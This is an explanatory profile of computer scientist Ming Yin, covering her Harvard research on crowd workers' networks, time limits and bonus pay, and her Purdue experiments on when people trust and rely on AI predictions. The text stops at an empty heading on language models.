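# Ming Yin: from crowdsourcing research at Harvard to human-AI decision making at Purdue

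## Career, awards and collaborators

Ming Yin is an associate professor of computer science at Purdue University in Indiana who runs experiments on how people work with computer systems. Purdue University, in its profile *Ming Yin*, describes two broad interests: how to use the contributions of large crowds to improve machine intelligence, and how to design intelligent systems that people can understand, trust and use well. Most of the recent work bears on a narrower question. When an AI model gives a person advice, what decides whether the person takes it, and can a designer arrange matters so that people take good advice and refuse bad advice? (Another Ming Yin, at Princeton, works on reinforcement learning, and profile sites sometimes merge the two.)

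### Crowds, advice and reliance

Yin began with research on crowdsourcing, in which many people recruited online do work, usually in small paid tasks. Requesters, who can be people or firms, post the tasks and pay the crowd workers who do them. Yin found most of her early participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for tasks such as labeling photographs or filling in surveys.

Much research depends on these small tasks. In her Harvard dissertation, *Peeking into the On-Demand Economy*, Yin (2017) gives the example of ImageNet, which relied heavily on Mechanical Turk workers to label more than ten million images. Computer-vision researchers used those labels to train the first systems that surpassed people at recognizing objects. Scientists also use the workers as experimental subjects, and Yin cites an estimate that more than 800 studies published in 2015 used data from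 Mechanical Turk. Judging how reliable these labels and studies are requires knowing something about the workers.

In Yin's later work, machines help people instead of the reverse. In AI-assisted decision making, an AI model makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Li, Lu and Yin (2024) write in *Decoding AI's Nudge* that this is done in fields from health care to finance. A loan officer, for example, might read an application, see whether a model trained on past loans recommends approving or refusing it, and then decide.

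Trust here means the officer's willingness to follow the model. An experimenter can ask about it in a questionnaire or infer it from behavior. The two measures can differ because an officer may say they doubt the model and still accept nearly everything it recommends. Reliance is how closely the officer's final decisions follow the recommendations. It is appropriate when the officer follows the model's correct recommendations and rejects its incorrect ones.

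An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the officer has 100 applications to decide and the model is right about 80 of them. An officer who copies every recommendation gets 80 decisions right. Now suppose the officer follows the model 80 times and overrules it 20 times, but can't tell which recommendations are bad. On average, 16 of the 20 overruled recommendations will have been good and 4 bad, so the officer gets only 68 decisions right. If the officer had overruled exactly the 20 bad recommendations, all 100 decisions would have been right, with the same amount of reliance on the model. No real officer could reach 100, because that would take knowing the answers already, but a better design could raise the score above 68.

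Researchers call accepting bad advice over-reliance and rejecting good advice under-reliance. Reducing one can increase the other. In an abstract held by the NSF Public Access Repository, Yin and two co-authors report that people who always saw a second opinion beside an AI model's recommendation over-relied less but under-relied more.

In the talk abstract *Accounting for Human Engagement Behavior to Enhance AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Yin (2024) says that how people engage with AI assistance is largely governed by heuristics and biases, more than by careful thought about their own strengths and the model's. She proposes that designers either present recommendations in ways that exploit or counteract these biases, or build models that anticipate how people will respond and adapt accordingly. Both proposals accept people's decision-making habits as they are. An alternative would be to train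 people to judge machines better.

### Education and posts

Yin earned a bachelor's degree in computer software at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011 and a doctorate in computer science at Harvard in 2017. Yiling Chen supervised the doctorate, and Barbara Grosz, Krzysztof Gajos and Siddharth Suri also served on the committee. Siebel Scholars, a program that honors graduate students, named Yin to its class of 2017.

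Yin did several industrial internships while at Harvard. Her first in the United States was at Xerox Research, where Yu-An Sun took her on and, by Yin's account, she learned to develop independent research from real-world problems. She also interned at the PARC research center in Palo Alto and at Microsoft Research's New York City and New England labs, according to the biography for her seminar *Peeking into the On-Demand Economy*, which shares its title with her dissertation. She returned to the New York lab as a postdoctoral researcher in 2017–18.

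Yin joined Purdue as an assistant professor in fall 2018. The university's trustees approved her promotion to associate professor on April 4, 2025, effective August 18, according to Purdue University's *Faculty promotions and tenure approved by trustees* (2025).

### What the collaborators brought

The acknowledgments in Yin's dissertation are unusually specific, and several of the habits she credits to other people are easy to recognize in her later work. Acknowledgments are written to be polite, though, so they are not a neutral record of where her ideas came from.

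Chen gave her freedom to choose problems and, according to Yin, taught her to examine a problem from several angles while keeping the high-level question in view. Chen's 2005 dissertation was about markets as a way to pool information to support decisions, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yiling Chen*. That subject is quite different from paying people to label photographs, but both concern what one can learn from many people who each contribute a little, and how incentives shape what they contribute.

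Yin calls Suri a pioneer of research on the on-demand economy, the wider market that matches customers with self-employed workers almost in real time. She writes that their collaboration, which began with her New York internship, "largely shaped" her philosophy of research. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, another mentor at the New York laboratory, taught her to back empirical observations with mathematically rigorous evidence, which matters in a field where a small difference between two groups of online participants can easily be noise.

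Mary Gray supervised Yin's New England internship in 2016. Yin credits Gray with teaching her to see systems made of people and technology in their cultural, political and economic contexts, and to consider the ethical and policy problems they raise. Yin also cites Gray and Suri's point that the AI of the time still needed some human intelligence, which crowd workers supplied.

Yin learned the perspective of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them, from Edith Law. They wrote a paper together on whether curiosity could motivate crowd workers alongside pay. Gajos, a member of her dissertation committee, shared cognitive experiments and commented on her research. Grosz encouraged her to take on difficult problems and seek an academic career.

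In the acknowledgments, Yin also thanks 31,339 crowd workers who took part in her studies, a count she believes is probably incomplete. With that many participants, she could vary one feature of a task at a time and compare large groups. She used this method in her dissertation research on how crowd workers behave and respond to pay, and later in her research on AI advice.

### Students and prize-winning papers

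According to Purdue University, Yin's papers have won three best paper awards and four honorable mentions. The awards come from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction; CSCW, which covers computer-supported cooperative work and social computing; and HCOMP, which covers human computation and crowdsourcing. Each of the three best papers had a doctoral student as first author.

Amy Rechkemmer led two of the award-winning papers. She arrived at Purdue in the fall of 2018, the same semester as Yin, with a computer science degree from the University of Michigan. Purdue University's *Amy Rechkemmer* lists Yin as her doctoral adviser. Rechkemmer and Yin's HCOMP 2020 winner, *Motivating Novice Crowd Workers Through Goal Setting*, belongs to Yin's older research on crowdsourcing and concerns how to train beginners for complex tasks. Their CHI 2022 winner, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*,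 belongs to Yin's human-AI research and examines how several indicators of a model's performance jointly affect people's trust in it.

Lu, a doctoral student of Yin's who came from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, wrote the CSCW 2022 winner with Patrick Li, Weilong Wang and Yin. The paper examines how AI-based credibility indicators, labels beside news stories showing whether an AI model classifies them as true, affect whether people spot false stories and whether they spread them when other people's opinions also influence them.

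The paper extends the loan officer's problem to news readers. Following such a label helps a reader only when the model behind it is right, and a reader who doubts a story may still share it. The same four researchers published a related study at CHI 2025 on readers who hear from both peers and experts.

Yin's four honorable mentions all came from CHI, in 2016, 2019, 2024 and 2025. Yin received the first as a doctoral student. Purdue University lists the years but not the paper titles.

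Lu's other work with Yin covers most of the group's themes: how people judge a model when they get little feedback on its performance, how to predict whether they will accept a recommendation, and how a second opinion affects them. Lu also interned at the Honda Research Institute, Microsoft and Autodesk Research, and was looking for a job in the 2024–25 academic year.

Xinru Wang started a doctorate under Yin in August 2019 after earning degrees in intelligence science and psychology at Peking University. Wang specializes in AI explanations, which are information shown with a recommendation about why the model made it. Wang's résumé lists joint papers with Yin on whether such explanations help decision makers and on what happens when a model's explanations change after an update. It also lists two CHI papers by a larger team, with Shuai Ma as first author and Xiaojuan Ma as last, on helping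 people judge when to believe the AI and when to believe themselves. Wang interned at Megagon Labs and Meta Reality Labs for parts of 2023 and 2024.

Xiaoni Duan, also a doctoral student of Yin's, has stayed closer to crowdsourcing. According to the SAI Conference's *Xiaoni Duan*, she works on improving the quality and reducing the biases of data annotations, the labels people attach to examples so that a model can learn from them. More recently, she has turned to how language models handle subjective tasks, where reasonable people may disagree.

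Chun-Wei Chiang and Zhuoyan Li have co-authored many of the group's papers. Chiang was first author of a CHI 2023 paper that compared groups and individuals using an AI model to assess the risk that a defendant would reoffend, and of a 2024 paper that used a language model as devil's advocate in group decisions. Li was first author of *Decoding AI's Nudge*, which models how different forms of AI assistance change the weight people give to each piece of information.

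### The CAREER grant and the ACTION Institute

In 2024 Yin received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. The five-year grant is the agency's most prestigious for early-career faculty. Yin's project is titled "Redesigning the Human-AI Interaction Paradigm for Improving AI-Assisted Decision Making." Purdue's *13 Purdue researchers earn NSF Early Career recognition* describes its aim as radically new, "engagement-oriented" designs that improve the decisions people make together with AI. The article mentions the fields of finance, law enforcement, education and cybersecurity.

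Yin proposed to develop and test three such designs, which Purdue University's *Purdue CS E-News May 2024* (2024) calls Human-Reflective AI, Human-Adaptive AI and Human-Behavior-aware AI. Papers from the group give some idea of what behavior-awareness involves. Developers ordinarily train a model to be as accurate as possible across all cases. Lu, Hasan Amin and Yin instead trained one to weight cases by how confident people were in their own judgment, because people accept advice more readily when they feel unsure. The aim is to make the person and the model more accurate together, so a model that is slightly less accurate alone may lead to better decisions.

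In 2021 Yin became a co-leader of a $1 million NSF-funded project on the long-run fairness of AI decisions, under Yang Liu of the University of California, Santa Cruz, according to Purdue University's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021).

She also leads research on human-agent interaction at the ACTION Institute (AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation), an NSF-backed center at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The institute's *Ming Yin* page gives her title as research lead. An agent here is an AI program that can take actions as well as offer recommendations. Purdue's computer science department gave her a leadership award for the role. Deciding whether to rely on AI is harder in this setting than in a loan office, because a security team facing an attack may have little time to check an agent's advice, and the attacker has a strong motive to make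 that advice wrong.

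## Harvard dissertation: how crowd workers behave and respond to pay

A requester on Mechanical Turk knows very little about the people doing the work. The site doesn't share their age or gender, or whether they know one another. In the first half of her 2017 dissertation, Yin tried to find out who these people are and how they work. In the second half, she studied what makes them do the tasks well, focusing mostly on pay.

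### Who the workers are

The makeup of the crowd changes with the time of day. Workers available at 8 a.m. Eastern time were older and more experienced than others, while those available at 2 a.m. included more newcomers and more people from the West Coast. Yin found the same pattern in two datasets from different years, so it is probably real.

She also had workers play economic games at four times of day. People at 2 p.m. put more money into a shared pot than people at 2 a.m., and people at 8 a.m. were more cautious with lotteries than people at 2 p.m. These results are shakier, because she made eleven comparisons, which also covered a third game, thinking tasks and personality, and only these two showed a difference. Their p-values were 0.025 and 0.043, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for even the three games.

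Requesters also tended to assume that crowd workers didn't know one another. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Suri and colleagues had used fieldwork and interviews to show that many workers help each other with paperwork, share tips about good tasks and keep each other company. In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) set out to map the whole network.

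To map which workers were in touch with each other, the researchers posted a task that paid $1 and was open to every worker on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't download this information because workers talk to each other outside the site. Each worker chose a nickname, answered some questions and swapped nicknames with other workers they knew. Entering someone's nickname added a link to that person on a map, which workers could explore and come back to later. A worker would rarely know a nickname without having been in touch with its owner, so a link was good evidence of contact. The researchers paid nothing per link, to avoid rewarding workers for inventing them.

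In August and September 2015, 10,354 workers completed the task, nearly all of the active workforce by Yin's estimate. Of these workers, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one link, and 994 of those belonged to a single connected cluster.

About 90% of the network's 5,268 links joined workers who talked on online forums, and 86% joined workers who talked only there. Workers on Reddit mostly passed on news of good tasks, while those on Facebook and a forum called TurkerNation formed more tightly knit groups and chatted more. Outside the United States, most linked pairs used private channels such as instant messages.

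The 13% figure is rough because some workers surely had contacts whose nicknames they never collected, and the task may have prompted a few new acquaintances. More than half of the workers without links also used forums, so tips could reach many workers outside the 13%. Linked workers had slightly higher approval ratings and tended to find the researchers' task sooner, but it's unclear from the data whether their contacts were the reason. The practical worry for anyone running experiments on the site is that participants may discuss the study with each other.

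### What a time limit costs

Mechanical Turk advertises that workers can choose their own hours. But each task has a time limit that starts when a worker accepts it, and a worker who misses it doesn't get paid. Yin checked the tasks on offer one day in May 2017 and found that about 85% allowed an hour or less.

To see whether looser time limits would help, Yin asked workers to judge whether customer reviews of car products were positive or negative. Each review took about 30 seconds and paid 5 cents, and a worker could do up to 100. In a 3×2 design, she varied the time limit (a minute, an hour or a day) and whether workers saw an estimate of how long a review takes. She included the estimate because workers might otherwise take a one-day limit as a sign that the task was hard.

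Of the 1,999 people who signed up, 1,379 took part. Workers given a day per review were more accurate than workers given a minute. They also accepted about 3% more reviews, a small difference partly because most people in every group accepted all 100. Workers with one-minute limits took more short breaks between reviews, while those with longer limits seem to have taken some of their breaks during reviews. Still, fewer than 10% of the one-day group left reviews waiting for more than two minutes on average.

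The estimate that workers would give up $0.82 an hour to control their own time comes from a separate survey about hypothetical tasks. Workers chose between a 30-second task with a one-minute limit for 5 cents and the same task with a one-day limit for 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 cents. Someone who would accept 3 cents for the longer limit, but not 2, values the extra time at between 2 and 3 cents. Yin used the lower figure for each person, which averaged 0.69 cents per task. At 120 tasks an hour, that is about $0.82, or roughly a seventh of the pay.

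About 70% of the 194 workers with consistent answers put some value on the extra time, but most of them would have given up less than a cent for it, which Yin's method counts as zero. The whole average therefore comes from the 23% who would have given up a cent or more, and they would have given up about 3 of their 5 cents. This minority said they valued flexibility highly, but Yin notes that what people say in a survey may differ from what they do when real money is involved.

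A second group started with the one-day limit and said how much extra they would need to accept a one-minute limit. They wanted more, at least $1.21 an hour on average. Yin links the gap to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they have it.

These results all come from one website, and Yin expects them to apply only to similar ones. For instance, giving Uber drivers more time to complete a job would annoy passengers who want a car quickly.

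### Whether higher pay improves the work

In 2010 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that crowd workers who were paid more per task did more tasks but did them no better. Their pay didn't depend on how well they did the tasks, so they had no financial reason to try harder. Yin and her co-authors tested bonuses that workers earned only by doing well.

Each worker did two tasks in a row. In one version, they had three minutes to click a green button that kept switching places with a gray one, and more than 400 correct clicks earned the bonus. In the other, they had to find all five differences between two pictures. The bonus was 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. It either stayed the same for both tasks, rose from 4 cents or fell to 4 cents. Workers learned the size of each bonus just before the task. The analysis covered 100 people for each of ten bonus patterns in each version.

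In the first round, in 2012, performance did not detectably differ between workers who could earn a 4-cent bonus on both tasks and those who could earn 32 cents on both. Changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 clicks more, from the first task to the second, than those who stayed at 4. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents did 64 clicks worse than those who stayed at 32. Typical scores were around 300.

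Yin also fitted all the results to one equation:

second score = C + α × first score + β × second bonus + γ × change in bonus

Here β measures the effect of the bonus's size, and γ measures the effect of a change in it. She could not distinguish β from zero for any measure of quality or effort, but γ was always positive. For button clicking in 2012, γ was 1.66, so a 10-cent rise was associated with about 17 extra clicks.

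Yin repeated the experiment in 2015–16, and the results were less clear. Cutting the bonus for clicking from 32 to 4 cents reduced clicks by 118, but raising it from 4 to 32 increased them by only 24, which could have been chance. In the picture task, raising the bonus clearly helped. But workers on a steady 4 cents also found fewer differences than workers on higher steady bonuses, so the size of the bonus did matter.

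Yin's explanation is anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against the first one we see. Suppose a worker's first task offers a 4-cent bonus. Having little else to compare it with, the worker takes 4 cents as the going rate, so 16 cents for the next task looks generous and worth some extra effort. To a worker who started at 32 cents, 16 cents looks like a pay cut. A worker offered 32 cents both times sees it as the going rate and works no harder than one offered 4 cents both times.

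This fits what Mason and Watts had noticed, that workers thought fair pay would be higher than what they had received, and named higher figures the more they had received. But Yin didn't ask her workers what they thought was fair, so her experiment doesn't test the explanation directly. She also left out about a fifth of the workers in 2012 because they couldn't say correctly afterward whether the bonus had changed. The effect is probably weaker among less attentive workers.

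The timing of a bonus matters too. In another experiment, 1,268 workers did 96 quick tasks. Each task showed a color word, such as "red" printed in blue, and workers had to name either the word or the color of its letters. Some tasks carried a 2-cent bonus for a correct answer within a second. Bonuses made people faster, even on tasks without one. They improved accuracy across the session only when the task type rarely changed. Bonuses generally worked best on the first task after a change, when people were most likely to make mistakes.

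### Deciding when to offer a bonus

A requester who offers a bonus on every task pays extra to many people who would have done well anyway. Yin and Chen looked for a way to decide, task by task, whether a bonus was worth offering to a particular worker.

They used an input-output hidden Markov model. "Hidden" means that each worker is in a state the requester can't see and has to infer from the answers. "Markov" means that the chance of moving to another state depends on the current state, not on earlier ones. The input is whether the task has a bonus, which can affect both the worker's state and the answer. The output is whether the answer is good.

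To fit the model, Yin had 50 workers each do nine word puzzles, with a bonus on about a fifth of the puzzles at random. Workers searched a grid of letters for every copy of a word, and finding more than 80% of them counted as a good answer. The data fitted best with two hidden states, which we can call diligent and slack:

- In the diligent state, workers gave good answers 90% of the time without a bonus and 87% with one.
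- In the slack state, they gave good answers 12% of the time without a bonus and 39% with one.
- Without a bonus, a diligent worker had an 8% chance of becoming slack at each task, and slack workers stayed slack.
- With a bonus, diligent workers stayed diligent, and a slack worker had a 9% chance of becoming diligent.

The model starts with a 67% chance that a new worker is diligent. If the first puzzle has no bonus and the worker does it badly, that chance drops to about 15%, because slack workers do badly much more often. A good answer would raise it to about 92%. The program updates this estimate after every puzzle.

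The next step is to work out whether a bonus would pay for itself. Yin assumed that a good answer was worth 15 cents to the requester and a bad one nothing, and that a bonus cost 5 cents if the worker earned it. Without a bonus, a slack worker on the last puzzle has a 12% chance of giving an answer worth 15 cents, which averages 1.8 cents. With one, the worker has a 43% chance of giving an answer worth 10 cents after the bonus is paid, which averages 4.3 cents, so the bonus is worth offering. For a diligent worker, the averages are 12.6 cents without a bonus and 8.7 cents with one, so it isn't.

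Earlier in the session, the program also has to count the effect on later puzzles, since a bonus might make a slack worker diligent. Finding the best plan exactly usually takes too much computation, because the program never knows the worker's state for sure. Yin tried three shortcuts:

- **Two-step look-ahead** considers only the next two puzzles.
- **MLS-MDP** finds the most likely sequence of states so far, assumes that it is right and follows the best plan for the worker's current state.
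- **Q-MDP** works out the value of offering or withholding a bonus in each state, then averages according to how likely each state is.

Two weeks after collecting the first data, she tested these policies and three simpler ones on new workers. Each policy had 50 workers, who together did 450 puzzles.

| Policy | Good answers | Cost of bonuses | Value to requester after bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
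| Never offer a bonus | 300 | $0 | $45.00 |
| Offer one on a random half of puzzles | 331 | $8.60 | $41.05 |
| Always offer a bonus | 349 | $17.45 | $34.90 |
| Two-step look-ahead | 322 | $1.90 | $46.40 |
| MLS-MDP | 395 | $2.00 | $57.25 |
| Q-MDP | 368 | $4.40 | $50.80 |

Yin reports in the introduction that the requester gained 27% to 64%, but that range describes only the best policy, MLS-MDP. It did 27% better than never offering a bonus, 39% better than offering bonuses at random and 64% better than always offering one. Never offering a bonus was the best of the simple policies. The other two adaptive policies beat it by 3% and 13%, and both differences could easily have been due to chance.

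Even the 27% may be partly luck. Under the model, no policy should get more than about 360 good answers from 50 workers, but MLS-MDP got 395. The model also implies a little over 210 from workers who never get a bonus, but that group gave 300. Some groups may have happened to contain better workers, or the model may leave out something about how people respond. Yin also simulated other kinds of workers, and the adaptive policies generally did about as well as the best simple policy or better.

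A more practical problem is that the program must know whether each answer was good before deciding on the next bonus. Requesters often can't check every answer, and a requester who already has all the correct answers may not need the workers. Yin suggests spot checks as a next step, which would mean planning when to check answers as well as when to pay bonuses.

MLS-MDP may also be unfair, since a steadily good worker might never be offered a bonus. It offered bonuses on an average of six of the nine puzzles to workers who did well on half or fewer, and on an average of about 0.5 puzzles to everyone else. Yin worries that good workers might leave, or that people might learn to do badly on purpose. The network study suggests this is more likely, since workers who talk to each other can compare what they were offered. She suggests giving accurate workers more work or larger bonuses instead.

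### Curiosity in place of pay

With Law and others, Yin also tested whether curiosity could keep people working. Workers transcribed short recordings from an article about the tennis player Roger Federer, without being told who it was about. They had to do three for a base payment of 45 cents and could then do up to 27 more for a cent each. Some workers also saw a question asking who the article was about, with or without clues that appeared as they worked. Among workers with no question or clues, 31% finished all 30 recordings. The figure was 47% both for those who saw the article's text fill in as they transcribed it and for those who saw pieces of a scrambled photo. The question alone didn't help (29%), and an unscrambled photo helped less (36%), perhaps because it revealed the answer too soon. Accuracy was about the same in all the groups. After correction, no group differed significantly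 from the workers with no question or clues, but the article text and the scrambled photo did show a clear effect once Yin accounted for how much people enjoyed the task and how competent they felt. The clues made little difference with two other articles that workers already found more interesting.

A recording took about a minute to transcribe, so after the first three, workers earned roughly 60 cents an hour. The pay was deliberately low to make it easier to tell whether people continued for some reason other than money. But the study also shows how a requester could use curiosity to get more work for less pay, possibly without workers realizing it. Yin raises this concern herself and thinks the method is better suited to citizen science, where volunteers help with research.

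## Experiments on when people trust a model's predictions

After her doctorate, Yin continued to recruit crowd workers for experiments, now measuring whether they took a machine's advice. Three papers, from 2019, 2021 and 2022, report the main experiments. In all three, lay participants from Mechanical Turk received predictions from the simple classifiers of the time, which gave yes-or-no answers and could not discuss or defend them.

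The task hardly changed from one experiment to the next. Workers read who the two people on a real speed date were, what one of them wanted in a partner, and how that person had rated the other. They predicted whether that person wanted a second date, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Anyone can attempt this without training, and the researchers knew the right answers because the daters had recorded them.

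### Stated and observed accuracy

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on held-out data, meaning past cases they didn't use to train it. This stated accuracy can be a poor guide in practice because new cases may differ from old ones. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how much stated accuracy affects people's trust in a model, and whether it still does once people know the model's observed accuracy, meaning its accuracy on their own tasks.

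In the first experiment, 1,994 workers each judged 40 dates. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. After the first 20 dates, everyone saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Some randomly chosen workers earned 10 cents per correct answer on top of a flat $1.50.

The stated figures were genuine. The researchers had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 held-out cases but made identical predictions on the 40 dates, so every worker got the same advice. If workers who read "95%" followed it more than workers who read "60%", the cause would therefore be the figure itself or chance, and not that the better model's advice looked more sensible.

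The researchers measured trust by behavior in two ways. The agreement fraction is the share of a worker's final answers that match the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the worker changed to the model's answer. Suppose a worker agrees with the model from the start on 14 of 20 dates and switches on 3 of the other 6. The agreement fraction is 85%, although most of those matches would have happened without advice. The switch fraction is 50%. Workers also rated their trust from 1 to 10 at the end.

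The table gives the share of the variation between workers that stated accuracy explained, a measure called eta squared.

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects were statistically significant but modest, and they shrank to a quarter of their size or less once workers had seen the scores. Before feedback, workers told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. After feedback, only a few large gaps in stated accuracy, mostly between 60% and the two highest figures, still had a detectable effect, and only on how often workers switched to the model's prediction. The bonus had no detectable effect.

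A second experiment, with 757 new workers, used observed accuracies of 55% and 100% and stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. After feedback, the higher stated accuracy still increased switching among workers who had seen the model get everything right, but it no longer made a detectable difference among those who had seen it score 55%, close to chance.

The third experiment compared the effects of different observed accuracies. For 1,042 workers, the model scored 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 dates and then gave everyone identical advice on the last 20. Workers who had seen a higher score followed the model more, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy also affected how much they followed it, even after a score of 55%, which seems to contradict the second experiment. The researchers suspect that the gap between 50% and 90% was large enough to produce a detectable effect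 and the gap between 60% and 90% was not.

Feedback may have changed people's behavior by showing them that the model was better at the task than they were. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had matched or beaten it. Even workers who had read that the model's accuracy was 90% or 95%, and then saw it score 80%, agreed with it more afterward, so they don't seem to have lost trust when it fell short of its stated accuracy.

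A sharper test came from 176 workers whose own scores fell between the model's stated and observed accuracy. For example, someone might score 70% with a model whose stated accuracy was 60% and whose observed accuracy was 80%. If they compared their score with the stated accuracy, they should trust the model less. But these workers generally followed it more, and in the groups given a stated accuracy of 60%, their switching rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. People seem to compare the model's observed performance with their own. As an exception, workers who scored below 55% with a model that had a stated accuracy of 90% and an observed accuracy of 55% did not clearly follow it more, perhaps because it had fallen so far short of its stated accuracy.

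This analysis was exploratory, and every worker got feedback, so some of the rise may come from having practiced on 20 dates. Still, it led the researchers to suggest a simple remedy, having people try a task themselves before they use a model for it. They also warn against judging a model on a few cases. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a 9% chance of scoring 65% or lower on 20 cases.

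### Judging a model without feedback

People who use a model often can't find out how accurate its predictions are. For example, a college that rejects an applicant never learns how that student would have done there. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, proposed that people in this situation judge a model's accuracy by whether it agrees with them on the cases they feel sure about.

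Lu and Yin first ran a pilot study with 315 workers to find dates that people felt sure about, rightly or wrongly. The first experiment opened with 20 of these dates, and the majority's answer was right on 14 of them. Each of the 301 workers saw one of three models, which matched the majority's answers on 40%, 70% or 100% of the dates. All three models were also right on 14. The workers received no feedback, and all of them then got the same advice on ten dates that people tend to feel unsure about.

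The numbers show how this habit can mislead. Take a worker who gives the majority's answer every time and compare the two extreme models:

| | Model that always agrees | Model that often disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees where the worker is right | 14 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Agrees where the worker is wrong | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Accuracy the worker would infer | 100% | 40% |
| Actual accuracy | 70% | 70% |
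| Worker's mistakes it could correct | 0 | 6 |

The model that always agrees with this worker can't help, even though it looks perfect, because it repeats every mistake the worker makes. The other model looks less accurate than a coin toss, but it is right on all six dates the worker gets wrong. Researchers call this complementarity. To benefit from it, the worker would still have to reject the model's advice on the six dates the model gets wrong.

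Workers favored the model that agreed with them. On the last ten dates, the high-agreement group switched to the model's prediction more often than the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. The high-agreement group also rated the model as more accurate, competent and understandable. They tended to follow it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so agreement made them rely on it more, but not more appropriately.

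In a second experiment, 466 workers learned after 20 dates that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. The accuracy they were shown affected how much they followed the model afterward, but how often they had agreed with it earlier had no detectable overall effect. When the model had scored 80%, workers who had often disagreed with it seemed to switch to its predictions slightly more, though this could easily be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who keep disagreeing with a model and then learn that it did well may start to doubt their own ability. That would fit the comparison people seemed to make in the 2019 study.

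The third experiment, again without feedback, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreements on cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it, but made no detectable difference if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may ignore disagreements that ought to alarm them. The evidence for this is weaker, however. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so the analysis kept only the 308 of 402 workers who had agreed with it on at most 8 of the 12 opening dates. Selecting people by what they did during the experiment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

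### Accuracy and confidence together

Many models also attach a confidence score to each prediction, which estimates the chance that the prediction is right. In principle, a user could learn more from these scores than from the model's overall accuracy, because they indicate which predictions to doubt. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested how people respond to stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence scores together.

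They divided 1,224 workers into eight groups. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, its observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55% or 95%, and its confidence scores were all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%. On the last 20 dates, every group got the same yes-or-no advice. Workers also estimated the chance that each prediction was correct.

The table shows how much a higher value of each figure raised each measure after feedback, in standard deviations.

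| Measure | Confidence scores | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions were correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made workers think the predictions were more likely to be right, but had no clear effect on whether workers followed them. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. The effect on belief may be partly anchoring, because workers saw a confidence score between 0 and 1 and then gave their own estimate on the same scale. Yin had also used anchoring to explain her bonus experiments.

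The model accuracy that workers observed had the largest effect on their behavior, and it misled some of them. On the last 20 dates, the model was right 80% of the time in every group, compared with about 63% for workers' own first answers. Workers who had seen the model score 55% would generally have done better to follow it more.

In the experiment on confidence scores, each worker saw only high scores or only low ones, so the results provide little evidence about whether people can use scores to pick out doubtful predictions, the main reason to display them. In an earlier experiment, though, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people were more likely to leave a decision to the AI when its confidence score was high, even when they couldn't see its prediction.

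### Whether switching measures trust

All seven experiments used one low-stakes task that the participants were bad at. The finding that stakes made no difference comes from comparing a flat fee with an extra 10 cents per correct answer. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach caution that this result may not extend to doctors making life-or-death decisions, and that their participants saw the model at work only briefly. Experts also know more about the task and may have better reasons to overrule a model. Later researchers have done little to study experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 had used novices.

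Raees and Papangelis also object that neither agreement nor switching shows whether people were right to follow the advice. Two people can follow a model equally often while one makes far better decisions, as in the loan officer example.

Many recent studies use measures that would distinguish two such people. They count how often people who start out wrong switch to the model's correct answer, and how often people who start out right resist its wrong advice. The objection limits what Yin's experiments can show about good decisions, but it weakens their central finding much less. They found that a model's stated or observed accuracy changes how much people follow identical advice.

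Researchers also disagree about whether following a model counts as trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) treats trust as an attitude, which questionnaires capture better than behavior does. In the *Why not both?* (2023) experiment, when participants switched to the model's answer, their trust scores were 5.5% higher but their reliance scores were 33.1% higher. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* defends behavioral measures, arguing that what people do is what matters and self-reports may not predict it. It favors measuring switching over measuring agreement, because people can agree with a model by coincidence.

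Yin's 2019 and 2022 papers call switching a measure of trust, while the 2021 paper calls it reliance. The distinction matters little for accuracy, since self-reports and behavior mostly moved together. It matters a lot for confidence scores, which appear to work when researchers measure only belief but not when they measure only switching.

Self-reported trust can still help designers. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant built on the language model Llama 3.1 gave users who reported low trust an explanation supporting its answer. Their under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

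### Advice from language models

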